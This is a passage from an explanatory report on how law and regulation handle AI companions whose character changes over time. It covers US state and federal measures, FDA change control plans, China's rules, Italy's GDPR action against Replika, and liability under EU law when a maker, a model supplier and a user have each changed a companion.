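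New York's law has been in force since November 2025. It defines AI companions partly as systems that remember past conversations and user preferences to personalise the interaction, so it clearly covers products that change through memory. The law requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and to refer users to crisis services. They must also remind users that they are not talking to a person when a conversation begins, though no more than once a day, and every three hours if it continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Neither state requires a maker to record a baseline of its companion's character or to tell users when that character changes.

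Legislators in Washington State and Oregon took up their own companion bills in early 2026. In Congress, the GUARD Act, which two senators introduced in October 2025, would ban companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. As introduced, it would not limit how a companion may change for the adults who use it.

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after release. The orders are part of a study, and the FTC did not accuse the companies of breaking the law. A company's answers about monitoring after release could show whether it knew about a problem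 before users complained.

US courts can also hold a maker liable for its product's design. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old Character.AI user to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

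### Approving a range of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a method that could suit companions, although it was developed for medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs the FDA's approval before making a significant change to such a device. Since 2022, it has been able to submit a predetermined change control plan, which asks the FDA to authorise a set of future changes together with the device. The FDA's 2024 guidance on devices that use AI gives the plan three parts:

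- **A description of the changes.** The manufacturer lists each planned change and explains whether it will affect every device or vary between patients or clinics.
- **A protocol for making them.** The manufacturer sets out what data it will use, how it will retrain and test the software, what results count as a pass, and how it will release the update.
- **An assessment of their impact.** The manufacturer compares the benefits and risks of each change, and considers how the changes might affect one another.

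The manufacturer can then make changes that follow the plan without submitting a new application. Changes outside the plan may need another review. The EU's exception for learning determined in advance is similar, but the FDA asks in its guidance for more detail about how the manufacturer will make and test each change.

Suppose a company sells a companion as a treatment for mild depression. Its plan might let the companion learn what tone a patient prefers and how often to send reminders, between one and four a week. Each month the company would test copies of the companion on conversations about worsening symptoms. If any copy failed to suggest professional help when it should, the company would restore that companion's previous settings. The plan could not authorise the companion to "become closer to the patient", because nobody could test whether a change stayed within that description.

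Most companions would not need such a plan. The FDA regulates software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, but not software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle, so it would usually not regulate a companion for loneliness. It could regulate one marketed as a treatment for depression. FDA advisers met in November 2025 to discuss mental-health devices that use generative AI. A maker of ordinary companions could still adopt such a plan voluntarily and combine it with the statistical tests that researchers have proposed for approving changes.

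### China and Italy

China's rules on human-like interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026, when two large companies withdrew their custom companions, leaving some users grieving. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had published a draft of the rules that gave unusual attention to change. The draft made providers responsible for safety during design, operation, upgrades and closure, and required them to find and correct "deviations" while the service was running. A major change in the service would have required a new security assessment.

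The draft would also have required providers to watch for signs of dependence, remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, give notice before withdrawing a companion, and get separate consent to train models on users' conversations. The draft shows how the regulator approached the problem, but the final wording determines what companies must do. Monitoring for dependence also reduces users' privacy, since a company can detect it only by analysing what people tell their companions.

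The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies whenever a company processes personal data, not only when it releases a product. Italy's data protection authority used it to order Replika to stop processing Italians' data in 2023 and to fine its maker, Luka, €5 million in 2025. The authority found that Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for its processing, that its privacy policy was inadequate, and that it had no effective way to check users' ages. The fine was not for drift, but the authority also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model behind Replika, including its risk assessments and the data it used.

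The GDPR could also help a user correct a companion's memory. A note such as "Dana finds her friends draining" is personal data even though the software inferred it. If the note is wrong, Dana can ask the company to correct it, and in some circumstances she can have it erased. Later notes based on it would need correcting too.

### Who is answerable when several parties have changed the companion?

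Suppose a companion's maker wrote its persona file and the rules for storing memories, another company supplied the model and later updated it, and Dana added a backstory and hundreds of ratings. After the update, the companion becomes harmful. All three have changed the system, but the law treats them differently.

Under the AI Act, the maker is normally the provider because it sells the companion under its own name. The supplier has separate duties for its general-purpose model. Dana has no duties under the Act, and shaping the companion's character does not make her responsible for it. The Act defines deployers as those who use an AI system under their own authority, but it excludes people who do so for personal, non-professional purposes.

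A company that changes a companion can become its provider. In an example from the Commission's transparency guidelines, a company that retrains an existing system and offers it under its own name becomes the provider of the new system, while the first provider remains responsible for the original. Under the Commission's *Article 25*, a clinic that turned an ordinary companion into a high-risk medical product would also become its provider. The original maker would have to share technical documents and known faults unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

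Responsibility is less clear when a maker changes a supplier's model only slightly. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a company becomes the provider of a modified general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training a small set of added weights for one companion would use far less. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must ensure that such a modification complies. The documentation could therefore go out of date without anyone being clearly required to update it.

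If Dana suffers harm, the product liability directive gives her a simpler route to compensation. She can claim from the maker of the whole companion, and also from the supplier if its model was a defective component that caused the problem. If both are liable, she can recover the full amount from either, and they can settle between themselves how to share the cost. The maker cannot reduce what it owes her by blaming the supplier. A court can reduce her compensation if she was at fault. Deliberately disabling a safety feature could count as fault, but the app invited her to give replies a thumbs-down.

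The maker could still have trouble recovering money from the supplier. If the new model behaves badly only when combined with Dana's old notes, the supplier can argue that its component was not defective. Saved versions would help the maker show what the update contributed. A contract requiring the supplier to give notice of updates and keep old models available would also help.

This arrangement depends on a commercial maker. If Dana built a companion on her own computer with a free framework such as OpenClaw, the directive would not cover the framework if its developers supplied it outside commercial activity. She might still have a claim against a company that sold her access to a defective model. But if the harm came from a persona file that the companion had rewritten, she might have nobody to claim against.
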